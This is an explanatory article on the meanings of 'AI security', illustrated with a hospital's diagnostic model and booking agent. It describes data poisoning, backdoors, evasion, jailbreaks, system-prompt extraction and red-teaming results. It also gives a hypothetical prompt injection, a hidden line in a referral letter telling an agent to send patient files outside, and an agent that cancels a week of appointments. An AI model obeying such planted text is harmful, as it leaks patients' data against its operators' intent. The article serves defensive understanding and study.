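# What "AI security" means: protecting AI systems and using AI to protect other systems

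## The different things "AI security" can mean

The term "AI security" is regularly used in several senses in computing and public policy. Most often it means protecting artificial intelligence systems against people who would steal, corrupt or trick them. It can also mean using AI to protect ordinary computers and networks, and different vendors sell products under each of these two meanings. A third meaning is protection against harm that AI itself does. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025), from the network equipment maker, describes the term as inconsistently defined among researchers, policymakers and practitioners. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), an agenda based on interviews and a workshop with experts from industry, government and civil society, lists it among the key terms that lack a precise, shared definition.

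A hospital might run two AI products: a diagnostic model that marks chest X-rays that may show a tumor, and a tool that alerts the IT staff when traffic on the hospital's network looks like an intruder's. If the director tells the board, "We are investing in AI security," the hospital may have hired specialists to find out whether anyone could tamper with the diagnostic model, or it may have bought a larger license for the network tool. The board would not know from that statement which kind of protection the hospital had paid for and which it still lacked.

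### The vocabulary of security

An asset is anything worth protecting. A hospital's assets include its patient records, its scanners and the software that schedules operations. An adversary is a person or group that wants to steal, alter or disable an asset. A vulnerability is a weakness that the adversary can use to do this, such as a server that lacks the latest update or a clerk who will read out a password over the phone. Security specialists consider all three together, because a vulnerability matters little in a machine that holds nothing of value and that nobody wants to attack.

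Computer security has three classic goals. Confidentiality means that secrets stay secret, so only the people treating a patient can read the result of an HIV test. Integrity means that nobody tampers with anything, so the blood type on file is the one the laboratory entered. Availability means that the service keeps working, so a surgeon can open the record at three in the morning. One definition of *vulnerability* in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, covers any bug, flaw or exposure that could lead to a failure of confidentiality, integrity or availability.

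Ransomware, which encrypts files so that attackers can demand payment for the key, is an attack on availability and a familiar danger to hospitals. Gekker and colleagues list the IT architecture of Britain's National Health Service among the factors that let a single leaked capability escalate into the global disruption of the 2017 WannaCry attack.

Several of the other definitions that NIST lists also cover weaknesses that an accident could trigger. A burst pipe, for example, can shut down a server room as thoroughly as a criminal can. Much security work still centers on the adversary because an adversary, unlike an accident, studies the defenses and changes tactics.

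### The vocabulary of AI systems

Here, a model is a program whose behavior comes from training on examples rather than from rules that someone wrote. Training sets a large collection of numbers, called the model weights, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. An AI system is the model together with the software, data and connections through which people use it. In the hospital, that includes the X-ray archive and the viewer on the radiologist's screen. A conventional system, such as a payroll database, works without a trained model.

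An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, for example by running code or sending messages. The hospital might add one that reads referral letters and books appointments. Gekker and colleagues describe agents that already run code, manage infrastructure and handle sensitive data. Such agents give an attacker more to target than a model that only returns a score.

Attackers can exploit the way models learn and respond. In data poisoning, they tamper with training data to change what a model learns. Someone with access to the hospital's archive could relabel scans of a certain tumor as healthy, and a model trained on those scans would learn to miss it. In prompt injection, attackers place instructions where a model will read and follow them. A referral letter could carry a line in white type that tells the booking agent to send the patient's file to an outside address. Prompt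 injection doesn't apply to the X-ray model, which takes in images and returns a score, because it has no written instructions to replace.

The classic security goals carry over to these attacks. The relabeled scans damage integrity, the doctored letter breaks confidentiality, and a flood of junk requests that stalled the X-ray model would reduce availability. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) builds on these goals to define AI security as an AI system's resilience against intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations. This definition is clear and useful, but it covers only cases where the AI is the asset being protected, and the term "AI security" doesn't require that.

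### Why the two words leave the question open

Linguists call a name such as "AI security" a noun compound, a string of nouns that works as a single noun. In English, the second noun normally gives the kind of thing and the first narrows it down, so AI security is a kind of security. *English noun-noun compounds in Conceptual Semantics*, a chapter in ten Hacken (2016), *Part I*, gives the example of beef stew, which is a kind of stew, and stew beef, which is a kind of beef. The first noun can narrow the second in very different ways. In the chapter's examples, a chocolate cake contains chocolate, a birthday cake is for a birthday, a marble cake only looks like marble, and a urinal cake is not food.

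Compounds with "security" vary too. "Home security" means protecting the home. "Password security" can mean protecting passwords from thieves or using passwords to protect something else. "Cloud security" usually means protecting data and programs on rented remote computers, though a firm could fairly use it for a protective service that runs on such computers. The first noun can also name the danger, as in "flood protection" and "fire safety", but that pattern seems rarer with the word "security".

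*Using the Web as an Implicit Training Set* (2019) summarizes a 1978 theory by the linguist Judith Levi that accounts for this ambiguity. In Levi's theory, speakers form many compounds by dropping a linking word from a longer phrase, and English lets them drop only nine: the verbs *cause*, *have*, *make*, *use* and *be*, and the prepositions *in*, *for*, *from* and *about*. For example, "an iron that uses steam" becomes "steam iron", and "a doctor for horses" becomes "horse doctor". In the same way, "security using AI" and "security for AI" both become "AI security", and a listener cannot tell which phrase the speaker started with.

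Even a listener who knew that the missing word was *for* could still misunderstand "AI security". Levi derives both "bug spray" and "pet spray" from "spray for", although bug spray kills bugs and pet spray helps pets. "AI security" can similarly mean protection for AI systems or protection against them.

The chapter in ten Hacken treats protection as a distinct relation, in which X protects Y from Z. In the compounds it lists, the second noun is the protector X, and the first is either Y, as in "lifeboat", or Z, as in "mosquito net". "Security" refers to the protection but not the protector, so the "AI" in "AI security" can be X, the tool that protects; Y, the thing that needs protection; or Z, the source of the danger.

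Most compounds of this kind are easy to understand because readers usually know enough about the world to pick the right meaning. A mosquito net keeps mosquitoes out, and home security protects homes from burglars. That background knowledge doesn't settle what "AI security" means, because a trained model can be a valuable target as well as an effective tool for defending or attacking other systems.

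Some compounds can be read in several ways without causing problems. The chapter gives the example of "boxcar", which can be read as a car that carries boxes or a car that looks like a box. Both can be true at once, since either reading picks out the same railroad cars. The chapter contrasts this with "football", which can mean a game or a ball. "AI security" is like "football" because its readings refer to different things. The hospital's two possible purchases involve different products and probably different staff, and buying one does not provide the other.

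Linguists disagree about whether anyone can list the possible links between two nouns. Levi tried to list them. Downing (1977), in *On the creation and use of English compound nouns*, argued that whether a new compound is appropriate depends on its use to the speaker and whether hearers can interpret it, not on general relations of meaning between the nouns. Downing's best-known example is "apple juice seat", for a seat at a table where someone had set out apple juice. The people in the room understood the phrase, but it would confuse anyone else.

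The dispute matters little for "AI security", since on either view the words alone do not settle the meaning. Downing's account does explain why specialists seldom notice a problem. The phrase has one obvious meaning among researchers who attack models and another among analysts who use AI to search network logs. It becomes confusing when it is used outside these groups, as in a budget or a job advertisement.

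Adding a preposition removes the term's ambiguity. Bruce Schneier, a writer and lecturer on computer security, distinguishes security *of* AI, security *with* AI and security *from* AI in *AI Security* (2026). Security of AI means protecting an AI system. Security with AI means using AI to defend something else, such as a network or a codebase. Security from AI means protecting people and systems against harm done by AI, whether attackers use it or it acts on its own.

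### Three questions that sort the uses

Political scientists met a similar problem in the early Cold War, when American politicians and scholars of very different views all said that their policies served "national security". Wolfers (1952), in *"National Security" as an Ambiguous Symbol*, warned that such a formula could allow everyone "to label whatever policy he favors with an attractive and possibly deceptive name". One of Wolfers's examples is the debate over the St. Lawrence Seaway, a shipping route that was plainly an economic project first. Its supporters spoke mainly of its value for defense in wartime, and some opponents also appealed to security, replying that an enemy could easily attack it.

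Wolfers objected to using the phrase "national security" "without specifications", but he did not want to retire the phrase, which still gave people a rough idea of what a speaker cared about. On his account, security is the absence of threats to values a nation has already acquired, and nations differ over which values they want to protect and how much protection they think they need.

Baldwin (1997), in *The concept of security*, turned the complaint into a method. The article first adjusts Wolfers's definition to "a low probability of damage to acquired values". Earthquakes show why. A building code does nothing to make an earthquake less likely, but it does make damage less likely, and that is what people want from it. Baldwin then sets out seven questions to ask of any appeal to security:

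- Security for whom?
- Security for which values?
- How much security?
- From what threats?
- By what means?
- At what cost?
- In what time period?

The article is mostly about states, but Baldwin holds that most of the analysis applies at any level, down to the family and the individual. Not every use of the word needs all seven answers; the number depends on the task.

Three questions are enough to sort the uses of "AI security": what needs protecting, from what, and by what means? The first combines Baldwin's "for whom" and "for which values". Baldwin defines security with those two alone and considers means only when comparing policies. Means are needed to define "AI security" because in one common use of the term, AI is the means of protection. Cost and degree of security matter a great deal to a hospital with a fixed budget, but they don't help distinguish the senses of the term.

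The sense of "AI security" depends on where "AI" appears among the answers. If AI is what needs protecting, the subject is security of AI. If AI is the source of the danger, the subject is security from AI. If AI is the means of protection, the subject is security with AI. The hospital's two systems are classified as follows.

| | Diagnostic model | Network monitoring tool |
|---|---|---|
| What needs protecting? | The model, its training scans and the accuracy of its results | Patient records, servers and connected medical devices |
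| From what? | People who would poison the training data, alter scans or copy the weights | Intruders, such as a ransomware gang |
| By what means? | Limits on who can change the archive, checks on new data, trial attacks | A trained model that flags unusual traffic |
| Sense of "AI security" | Security of AI | Security with AI |

If the director had meant a course that teaches staff to recognize scam emails written by AI, the AI would have appeared in the second row, and "AI security" would have meant security from AI.

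The questions are less useful when their answers are very broad. Baldwin notes that if national security covers threats to everything a state values, the term becomes almost a synonym for the national interest and no longer distinguishes one policy goal from another. "AI security" could become too broad in the same way if it means protecting everything anyone might want from AI.

Some scholars hold that "security" is an essentially contested concept, so loaded with values that no evidence or reasoning could settle its proper use. Baldwin doubts this, partly because there was little real debate about the concept. Writers often gave no definition, and those who did rarely defended it against another. Baldwin thinks the concept is instead confused or poorly explained. In *Security*, a later philosophical study, Welch still calls the word "poorly theorized and over-contested".

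The hospital's case fits Baldwin's diagnosis well. Someone who sells network monitoring has no reason to deny that diagnostic models need protection too, and a director who answered the three questions would clear up the board's confusion in a sentence. Other disputes may be harder to resolve. Gekker and colleagues, who want a standard vocabulary for the field, caution that some differences in wording reflect real disagreements about assumptions or goals, and that people should record these disagreements rather than try to settle them by definition.

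The hospital also has to ask these questions about each task it pays for, because one product can belong under two headings. Suppose the network tool keeps learning from the traffic it monitors. An intruder could send slightly odd traffic for weeks, until the tool classified it as normal, and then begin the real attack. Sending that traffic is data poisoning, and guarding against it is security of AI, even though the hospital bought the tool for security with AI.

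## AI security as protecting AI systems from attackers

In one narrow sense, AI security means protecting AI systems from adversaries, as when a hospital guards its network tool against traffic that an attacker has gradually doctored. General Paul Nakasone, then director of the US National Security Agency (NSA), used the term this way in 2023 when he told an audience at the National Press Club that AI security is about protecting AI systems from "learning, doing and revealing the wrong ...", according to Breaking Defense's *NSA chief announces new AI Security Center*.

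The best argument for keeping the term this narrow is that people can act on it. A team protecting a diagnostic model from attackers can list who might attack it, try the attacks on a copy and count how many succeed. No team could do that for every harm that might involve AI. The work also calls for unusual skills, since the staff who run the hospital's firewall seldom know how a relabeled scan changes a model, and few of the radiologists who use the model think much about intruders. Managers are more likely to notice that nobody is doing this work if it has its own name.

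### Four versions of the definition

People who accept the narrow sense still define its scope differently. The NSA keeps Nakasone's wording on its *Super Intelligence Security Center* web page, but replaces "AI" with "SI" and adds a list of what needs protecting. The *International AI Safety Report*, as quoted in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, defines security as resilience to technical interference. The table lists these definitions alongside the one in *AI Safety vs. AI Security* and the one Cisco published in December 2025.

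| Source | What the definition covers | What it leaves out or leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| NSA | Digital attacks on training data, models, their abilities and their life cycles, as well as theft and damage | Who decides what counts as "the wrong thing" |
| *AI Safety vs. AI Security* | Intentional attacks on an AI system's data, algorithms or operations | Any failure that involves no adversary |
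| *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* | Unauthorized use, attacks on availability, loss of integrity, and accountability for AI | Confidentiality, at least by name |
| *International AI Safety Report* | Technical interference, such as cyberattacks or leaks of a model's source code | Whether a misleading sentence in a letter counts as technical interference |

Suppose the hospital's booking agent misreads a genuine letter and cancels a week of appointments. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* would not define this as a security problem, because nobody attacked the agent. The NSA's phrase about AI systems doing the wrong thing would cover the case if taken alone, but the agency also mentions attacks, thefts and damage.

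Cisco's definition covers part of it. The company added accountability to the classic goals because organizations now give agents permissions and access that used to belong to people, and it wants the agents' actions to stay transparent, auditable and controllable. If the hospital could not find out which letter had set off the cancellations, Cisco could fairly call that a security failure even though no attacker was involved. This moves toward the wider usage, in which AI security means keeping AI systems to their intended objectives.

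Two smaller differences matter less than they seem to. Cisco's one-sentence definition omits confidentiality, but its report lists confidentiality among the principles behind the definition, so the omission is probably a matter of drafting. The *International AI Safety Report* mentions leaks, which can happen without an attacker, as when an employee accidentally leaks source code. Most security teams would want to prevent that leak anyway, because an adversary could use the code afterward.

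### What attackers can make a model learn, do and reveal

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks that exploit how models learn and respond, and of defenses against them. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a NIST taxonomy by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), counts more than 11,000 papers on the subject between 2021 and July 2024. It sorts attacks mainly by the attacker's goal, and most of its categories fit under one of the NSA's three verbs.

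Poisoning changes what a model learns. An attacker may want to make the model too inaccurate to use, or to make it fail only on a few chosen cases. A backdoor is a subtler attack in which the model works normally until its input contains a trigger that the attacker has chosen. A diagnostic model with a backdoor could read thousands of test scans correctly and still miss a tumor on any scan that carried a certain small mark.

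Buying a model does not avoid the danger. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which backdoors survived both further training by a later user and additional safety training. Large language models raise a further problem because they learn from enormous collections of text, much of it gathered from websites that developers do not control. The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) warns that developers will probably discover poisoned data only after training, if at all. It therefore tells them to record where public training data came from and when they obtained it.

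Attackers can also use an evasion attack, in which they alter an input, often in ways a person would not notice, so that a finished model misreads it. Researchers have used such changes to make vision systems mistake stop signs for speed limit signs and self-driving cars swerve into oncoming lanes. The hospital's X-ray model faces this risk even if nobody tampered with its training data.

Prompt injection is a similar attack on systems that follow written instructions. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish direct attacks, in which the attacker is the system's user, from indirect ones, in which the attacker plants text in a document or web page that the system later reads. The doctored referral letter is an indirect attack, since the booking clerk who opens it did nothing wrong and may not notice anything odd.

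Several kinds of attack make a model reveal private information. Membership inference lets an attacker determine whether a particular record was in the training data. If the hospital had trained a model only on patients from its HIV clinic, finding a patient's record there would reveal the patient's diagnosis. Other attacks recover the training data itself or a company's private instructions to its chatbot. In one set of experiments that Vassilev and colleagues describe, a small set of fixed questions extracted more than 60% of such instructions for some combinations of model and data.

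In model extraction, an attacker sends a model many queries and studies the answers to try to work out how it is built or to produce an imitation. Exact copying in this way is impossible, according to research that the taxonomy cites, and even a copy that merely behaves the same can take an impractical amount of computation. But researchers have recovered one layer of commercial language models through ordinary queries. Attackers often want such details because they can design better attacks on a model they understand.

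The three verbs fit some attacks poorly. For example, an attacker can feed a model inputs that use up so much computation that other users have to wait, and it is a stretch to say that a stalled model has done the wrong thing. The NSA's longer definition covers these attacks by naming availability.

Jailbreaks are harder to classify. In a jailbreak, a user gets a model to produce something its developer has forbidden, such as malicious code. The user is the attacker, and the person harmed may have no connection with the system. Vassilev and colleagues created a separate category for generative AI, called misuse, and include it because the attacker defeats a restriction set by the system's owner. By that reasoning, the restriction is part of the asset that security protects, even though its purpose is to protect other people.

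Agents have made the subject more urgent because they act on what they read. The 2025 taxonomy devoted less than a page specifically to agents, although it also discussed them elsewhere. On November 9, 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft of the next edition, which focuses on attacks on agents and adds a separate index of these attacks. The public can comment until December 18.

### Why developers cannot simply patch a model

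A programmer can usually fix a flaw in a conventional program by finding and rewriting the faulty lines, then sending customers a patch. A model's behavior comes from its weights, and nobody can identify the few numbers that make it follow instructions in a stranger's letter. This difference is the main reason many specialists treat protecting AI systems as a separate discipline.

Prompt injection shows the difference because it resembles an older problem that programmers learned to fix. Many websites build database commands from text that visitors type. If a site does this carelessly, a visitor can type text that the database runs as a command, and so read or change all its records. Security specialists call this SQL injection, after the language of the commands. Programmers prevent it by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as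 a command.

Vassilev and colleagues compare prompt injection to SQL injection because in both an attacker disguises instructions as data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C accepts that the flaws look alike but argues that the fix for SQL injection doesn't work for prompt injection. A language model predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, and nothing inside the model separates the hospital's instructions from the stranger's letter. Developers can mark the letter as data, or train the model to give their own instructions priority, but these measures only make an attack less likely to work.

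David C, a technical director at the NCSC, proposes thinking of the model as a "confused deputy", an established term for a program tricked into misusing its authority by someone who has less of it. Programmers can usually fix this flaw, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and concludes that their owners should plan for the trick to succeed sometimes.

The hospital would then have three options and would probably need all of them. One is to ask the developer to retrain the model on examples of attacks. Retraining takes time and doesn't cover attacks that nobody has thought of yet. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* points out that it may also make the model less accurate or less fair on non-malicious inputs.

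It could also limit the model with ordinary software that the model cannot override. David C recommends a rule from a public exchange between two software developers that a model should have only a party's privileges while it handles that party's text. A stranger has no right to open patient files, so the booking agent should lose access to them while it reads a stranger's letter. However, an agent that can't look up a patient's history while reading the referral may book the wrong clinic.

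The hospital must accept any remaining risk or do without the agent. The UK government's code likewise states that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems despite the controls. Developers who find a threat they cannot resolve must tell the organizations that run the system, and those organizations must tell its users.

A website owner who does everything right can eliminate SQL injection, but the owner of a booking agent has no comparable way to eliminate prompt injection. In other respects, the contrast with ordinary software is easy to exaggerate. Programmers knew how to prevent SQL injection long before most websites did so, and by David C's account the attacks peaked around 2010, more than a decade after their discovery. Many old machines never receive a patch, and the limits David C recommends for agents are familiar security engineering.

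#### A proof that guardrails must fail

NIST has backed a stronger claim, that no fixed set of guardrails can stop every forbidden prompt. Vassilev (2025) argues for this in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, using Gregory Chaitin's later version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Gödel showed in 1931 that no finite set of rules of a certain kind can prove every truth of mathematics. Chaitin's version concerns the length of computer programs.

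The argument starts from a checker, a procedure that accepts a statement only when given a valid proof of it. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because an attacker can always make one longer by adding a harmless sentence in front. For any number n, only finitely many programs have length n or less, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n" is therefore true for infinitely many forbidden prompts x.

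Suppose the checker could confirm the statement for even one of them. Someone could then write a program that searches through all prompts and all proofs, stops at the first confirmed case and outputs that x. This program needs a fixed amount of code plus about log₂ n bits to store n, so for large n its total length is far below n. This contradicts what the checker confirmed, which is that no short program outputs x. The checker can therefore never confirm the statement, even where it is true.

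The theorem does not by itself show that some forbidden prompt will get past any given filter. It shows that the checker cannot establish a truth about how long a program must be to produce a prompt. A guardrail has to decide whether to block the prompt, and it can do that without knowing anything about program lengths. For example, a filter that refused every prompt would be useless, but it would let no attack through.

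The conclusion may still be right about every filter that leaves a system useful. Vassilev gives more direct grounds for it in the same paper, such as the endless ways people can phrase, disguise or spread out a request. They also support the advice NIST drew from the work in June 2026, that organizations should keep searching for new attacks, keep updating their guardrails and prepare to recover quickly when an attack succeeds. Vassilev's goal is to make finding the next attack cost more than attackers can afford.

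### How often attacks succeed

Two large competitions give some idea of how far defenders are from that aim. Both took place on a platform run by the company Gray Swan and used red teaming, in which people attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses.

Gray Swan held the first competition with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, from March 8 to April 6, 2025. Participants competed for $171,800 in cash prizes by trying to make agents built on 22 language models break their rules in 44 specified ways. Gray Swan (2025) counted about 1.8 million attempts and 62,000 successes, or roughly 3.4%. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), the paper on the competition, gives an example in which a user talks an assistant into opening and disclosing another patient's medical records.

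The 3.4% success rate can understate the risk from skilled attackers because it also counts every clumsy or exploratory attempt. The organizers then used the competition's data to build a standard test. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports that attacks on that test succeeded nearly 100% of the time across all the agents and rules. An attacker who can start from other people's successful attacks has a much better chance than the average participant had.

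The second competition dealt only with indirect prompt injection. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report that 464 participants tried 272,000 times to hijack 13 leading models and succeeded 8,648 times. The success rate was 0.5% against the most resistant model and 8.5% against the least resistant. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and its British counterpart helped analyze the results.

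Those percentages describe single attempts, but an attacker with a list of email addresses can make many. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would have a 50% chance of at least one success after 8 tries against the weakest model and about 140 against the strongest. Real attempts are not independent, because a skilled attacker learns from each failure and a hospital might notice repeated strange letters. Still, the calculation shows why CAISI concluded from its own earlier experiments that testing repeated attempts may give a more realistic picture. Based on the same experiments, CAISI also recommended that testers keep adapting their attacks, since a system that resists known attacks may fall to new ones.

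The overall rates in the two competitions are close, at 3.4% and 3.2%, but they are weak evidence of whether defenses improved in between, because the models, kinds of attack and participants differed. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, which all develop models, helped write the 2026 paper. Their involvement gave the researchers access and expertise, but it also raises a question about independence, because the study tested products like their companies' own. However, the companies had little to gain from the main finding that attackers succeeded against all 13 models.

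Testing has continued as developers have released newer models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the company Reflection, lists further rounds of Gray Swan's competition through August 2026. In these rounds, participants try to make agents leak private data, destroy files, compromise systems or move money while the agents do realistic work such as coding.

### Ordinary breaches of AI systems

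A skeptic could accept all this and still argue that real attackers rarely use these methods. Someone who wants a hospital's patient files doesn't need to craft a poisoned scan if they can guess a weak password, steal a login, exploit an old server or bribe an employee. On this view, most breaches of AI systems are ordinary software breaches, and "AI security" is a new name for work that security teams already do.

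Much of this is true, and official bodies concede it. Nakasone called AI security "principally a cybersecurity responsibility" and put the NSA's center inside the agency's existing cybersecurity center for that reason. The UK government treats AI security as a subset of cyber security. Most of the 13 principles in its code would suit any important software. They include keeping a list of assets, controlling access, checking suppliers and planning for incidents. It would be a mistake for a hospital to neglect these measures to focus on backdoors.

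The objection also shows that the narrow definition is ambiguous. "Protecting AI systems from attackers" can define the work by the asset under attack, which would include a stolen password to the scan archive, or by the method of attack, which would include only attacks on the way models learn and respond. Vassilev and colleagues define it by method. They say that AI systems face both kinds of attack, and they leave the conventional kind to conventional taxonomies. That division is sensible for a reference work, but a hospital that relied on their taxonomy alone would have no defense against the stolen password.

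The objection goes too far in treating the frequency of ordinary breaches as a reason to drop the specialty. Strong passwords and updated servers don't stop the booking agent from obeying a letter, because the letter arrives through a normal channel and the agent is supposed to read it. The two kinds of attack can also work together. An intruder with a stolen password might relabel a few hundred scans in the archive without removing any files, and the damage would last after the hospital had changed every password. To repair it, someone would have to know that training data can be a target. Vassilev and colleagues reach a similar view from studies of real vulnerabilities, which suggest looking at data, models, software, networks and storage together.

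Even if only one breach in fifty involved a model's own weaknesses, someone would still need to understand that breach. The objection does show that this person should probably work with the security team rather than in a separate department.

### The deployed system or the model weights

People who accept the narrow definition disagree about which asset should take priority. Some prioritize deployed systems, such as a hospital's diagnostic model, a booking agent, or a bank's chatbot. Others prioritize the model weights that a leading AI developer keeps on its own computers. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* lists both among the assets to protect.

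Weights need protection because a thief who copies them can use the model without the developer's filters, monitoring or usage limits. The developer can close the account of a user who reaches the model over the internet, but can't cut off someone who has copied the weights. According to Vassilev and colleagues, a person who controls a model can also train it further so that it stops refusing harmful requests. The loss is permanent because the developer can't recover every stolen copy.

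How much the theft of a model matters depends on what the model can do. In the working draft *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, Rescorla (2026) judges that existing models are already capable enough to help attackers, including in sophisticated cyberattacks. In their talk *The AI Security Landscape*, Lahav and Nevo argue that developers must protect advanced AI against attackers as formidable as nation-states, both for national security and to prevent thieves from bypassing safety measures. Many of the talk's recommendations come from a report on the subject by RAND, the American research organization where Nevo works. Nakasone had the same danger in mind when he spoke of foreign actors stealing American AI capabilities.

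Harriet Farlow founded Mileva Security Labs in 2023 to raise awareness of AI security, and found it a poor business at first. Farlow says in BusinessThink's *Harriet Farlow’s AI cybersecurity journey to startup leadership* that the job meant telling people to care about something they had never heard of, when the only evidence was classified. Farlow argues in the summary of a talk at the security conference Black Hat MEA that current cybersecurity frameworks are not enough for threats to AI, such as malicious code hidden in models that anyone can download.

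To practitioners who secure deployed systems, the growing concern with theft of model weights by foreign states can look like a distraction. If officials and funders take "AI security" to mean keeping weights away from rival governments, they may neglect the thousands of organizations that are connecting models to patient records and bank accounts. Protecting the weights better would not help any of these organizations with prompt injection. The worry is reasonable, but it rests on practitioners' impressions of where attention is going, and some of the evidence points the other way. American and British government institutes and several leading developers have backed competitions on agent hijacking. The UK government's code of practice is mostly about building and running systems, and only one of its provisions covers the confidentiality of weights.

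The two tasks also require different expertise. Weights are stored as files, and governments and banks have worked for decades on keeping files from spies. Protecting weights takes little knowledge of how models learn, except when the risk is extraction through queries. The skeptic's objection about ordinary breaches therefore applies more strongly to weights than to deployed systems, although defending any file against a determined state is much harder than ordinary security work.

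For a particular organization the choice is often easy, because the two assets tend to have different owners. A hospital that rents a language model over the internet never holds the weights, so it can't protect them, but it can limit what the model may do with a stranger's letter. The developer can guard the weights perfectly and still sell a model that follows instructions in white type. If the developer publishes the weights, no one needs to steal them, but every hospital that uses the model still has to defend it. That may even become harder, since attackers can study the published weights. Vassilev and colleagues note that attacks developed on open models can also succeed against closed ones.

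## AI security as keeping AI systems to their intended objectives

Some people use "AI security" broadly to mean the functions, procedures and policies that keep AI models and applications aligned with intended objectives. This sense covers mistakes as well as attacks. If the hospital's booking agent misreads a genuine letter and cancels a week of appointments, patients miss their scans just as they would after an attack.

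Gekker and colleagues want AI security standards to protect systems from unintentional failures as well as attacks. The *Glossary of Terms* from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes free security guidance, includes "unintended harm with security consequences" in its definition of an AI cybersecurity incident. The security vendor NordLayer lists "unsafe autonomous actions" among the things AI security protects against.

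This use of the term is practical because staff have to deal with a failure before they know what caused it. If the hospital finds its calendar empty on Monday morning, someone has to stop the agent, restore the appointments and read the logs, whether or not the letter turns out to be malicious. The same limits also help in both cases, since an agent that needs a clerk's approval to cancel more than five appointments can't do much damage, however it goes wrong.

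### Functions, procedures and policies

Functions are what software does while the AI system runs. Access control determines who may use the system and what the system may reach. Filters check what goes into a model and what comes out. The trade publication SC Media describes output scanning, which looks for patterns of restricted data in a model's responses. At the hospital, such a filter could stop any message containing a patient number from going to an outside address. Logs record what the system did and for whom, but SC Media warns that when people share one API key, a kind of password for programs, security teams cannot trace an action to a particular person.

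Procedures are steps that people follow, such as testing, change control and incident response. Before the hospital releases the booking agent, staff might run it on 200 old referral letters and compare its bookings with the ones clerks made. Change control means repeating such tests before any change takes effect. This matters especially for a rented language model, because the developer may replace it with a version that reads some letters differently. For incident response, staff decide in advance who may switch the agent off at night and who calls the patients. Digital Watch's *US-UK Guidelines for secure AI system development* summarizes official advice that covers many of the same steps, including incident management, monitoring and control of updates.

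Policies state what an organization allows, such as who may deploy which system and with which data. OWASP's *General controls* advises organizations to list the AI they already use, analyze the risks, write a first policy and then build as much of it as possible into tools and procedures. For example, a hospital may have a policy that patient files stay inside the hospital. A message filter can enforce the policy so that it doesn't depend on every clerk remembering it, but staff need a procedure for reviewing blocked messages to notice if the filter is also stopping urgent letters to family doctors.

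A team concerned only with attackers would also want most of these controls. The wider definition differs mainly in the purpose it gives them, and that purpose is harder to define than it seems.

### Whose objectives count

The developer of an AI agent may want it to avoid giving medical advice, the hospital using it may want it to put urgent cases first, and a patient may want the earliest appointment. The phrase "aligned with intended objectives" does not specify whose objectives should take priority.

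*Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) treats "intent preservation" as a security property. It writes the trusted sources of intent as Z = (O, R, D), where O is the organization's policies and legal obligations, R is the responsibilities and limits of the agent's role, and D is the developer's intent. When these conflict, a fixed order of precedence applies. The user's objective is not part of Z. The system checks each user's request against Z, so a patient could move their own appointment but not look up a neighbor's.

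Leaving the user out makes sense because the user may be the attacker. But the scheme assumes that the organization's policies are authentic and uncompromised, and it includes no check on whether they are good. If a manager told the agent to give the earliest appointments to private patients, in breach of the hospital's duty to treat by need, the agent would preserve the organization's intent by obeying. A patient who persuaded it to treat everyone equally would count as having caused a security failure.

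*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) argues that people who define AI safety as alignment with human goals confuse system requirements, which state what a system should do, with safety properties. A system can meet well-intentioned specifications and still be dangerous, especially if it is complex and nobody knows all the ways it can fail. The objection applies equally to a definition of AI security based on intended objectives. A booking agent told to fill every canceled slot quickly might offer the slots to whoever answers messages fastest. It would be doing exactly what the hospital intended, but older patients would wait longer for their scans.

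Computer security has long used the idea of an intended function. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses an established definition of system integrity, under which a system performs its intended function unimpaired, free from unauthorized manipulation. The wider definition of AI security also refers to the intended function but leaves out manipulation, so it includes failures that no attacker caused.

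It therefore covers accidents, a model's own misbehavior, and drift, in which a model gets worse because the world no longer matches its training data. If the hospital buys a new scanner that produces slightly brighter images, the diagnostic model may start to miss tumors even though nobody has tampered with anything.

Many people would call keeping AI systems to their intended objectives a problem of AI safety, but the Palo Alto Networks vendor page *What Is AI Security?* states that effective AI security ensures that AI systems "operate as intended". *Security-First AI* (Tallam, 2025) uses the same phrase to describe AI safety, and reserves security for protection against manipulation and unauthorized access. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* also places alignment with human values under safety.

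### Sorting threats by intent

In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Ohio State University computer scientists Lin, Sun and Shroff propose a simpler rule that security deals with intentional threats and safety with unintentional ones. They define AI safety as avoiding unintended harm to individuals, environments or institutions, despite uncertainty about inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use.

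The main example comes from sending messages. Suppose the hospital's pharmacy sends a dose of 250 milligrams to a ward, and electrical noise changes it to 950. To catch such errors, the pharmacy can also send a checksum, a short value calculated from the message. A very crude checksum adds up the digits. The pharmacy sends 250 with the checksum 7, the ward adds 9, 5 and 0 to get 14, and the mismatch shows that something went wrong.

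The checksum doesn't stop an attacker, whom cryptographers traditionally call Eve. She can change the dose to 950, calculate the new checksum, 14, and send both. Real systems use better formulas, such as the cyclic redundancy check (CRC) in the paper's example, but anyone can calculate CRC(m) for a message m. A message authentication code, written MAC(m, k), fixes this by also depending on a secret key k that the pharmacy and the ward share. Eve can still alter the dose, but she can't produce a matching code without k.

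The same damage to a message therefore calls for different tools depending on whether someone is causing it deliberately. This is a good reason to consider attackers when designing a system, but a weaker reason to split the work between two teams, because a message authentication code also detects damage from random noise.

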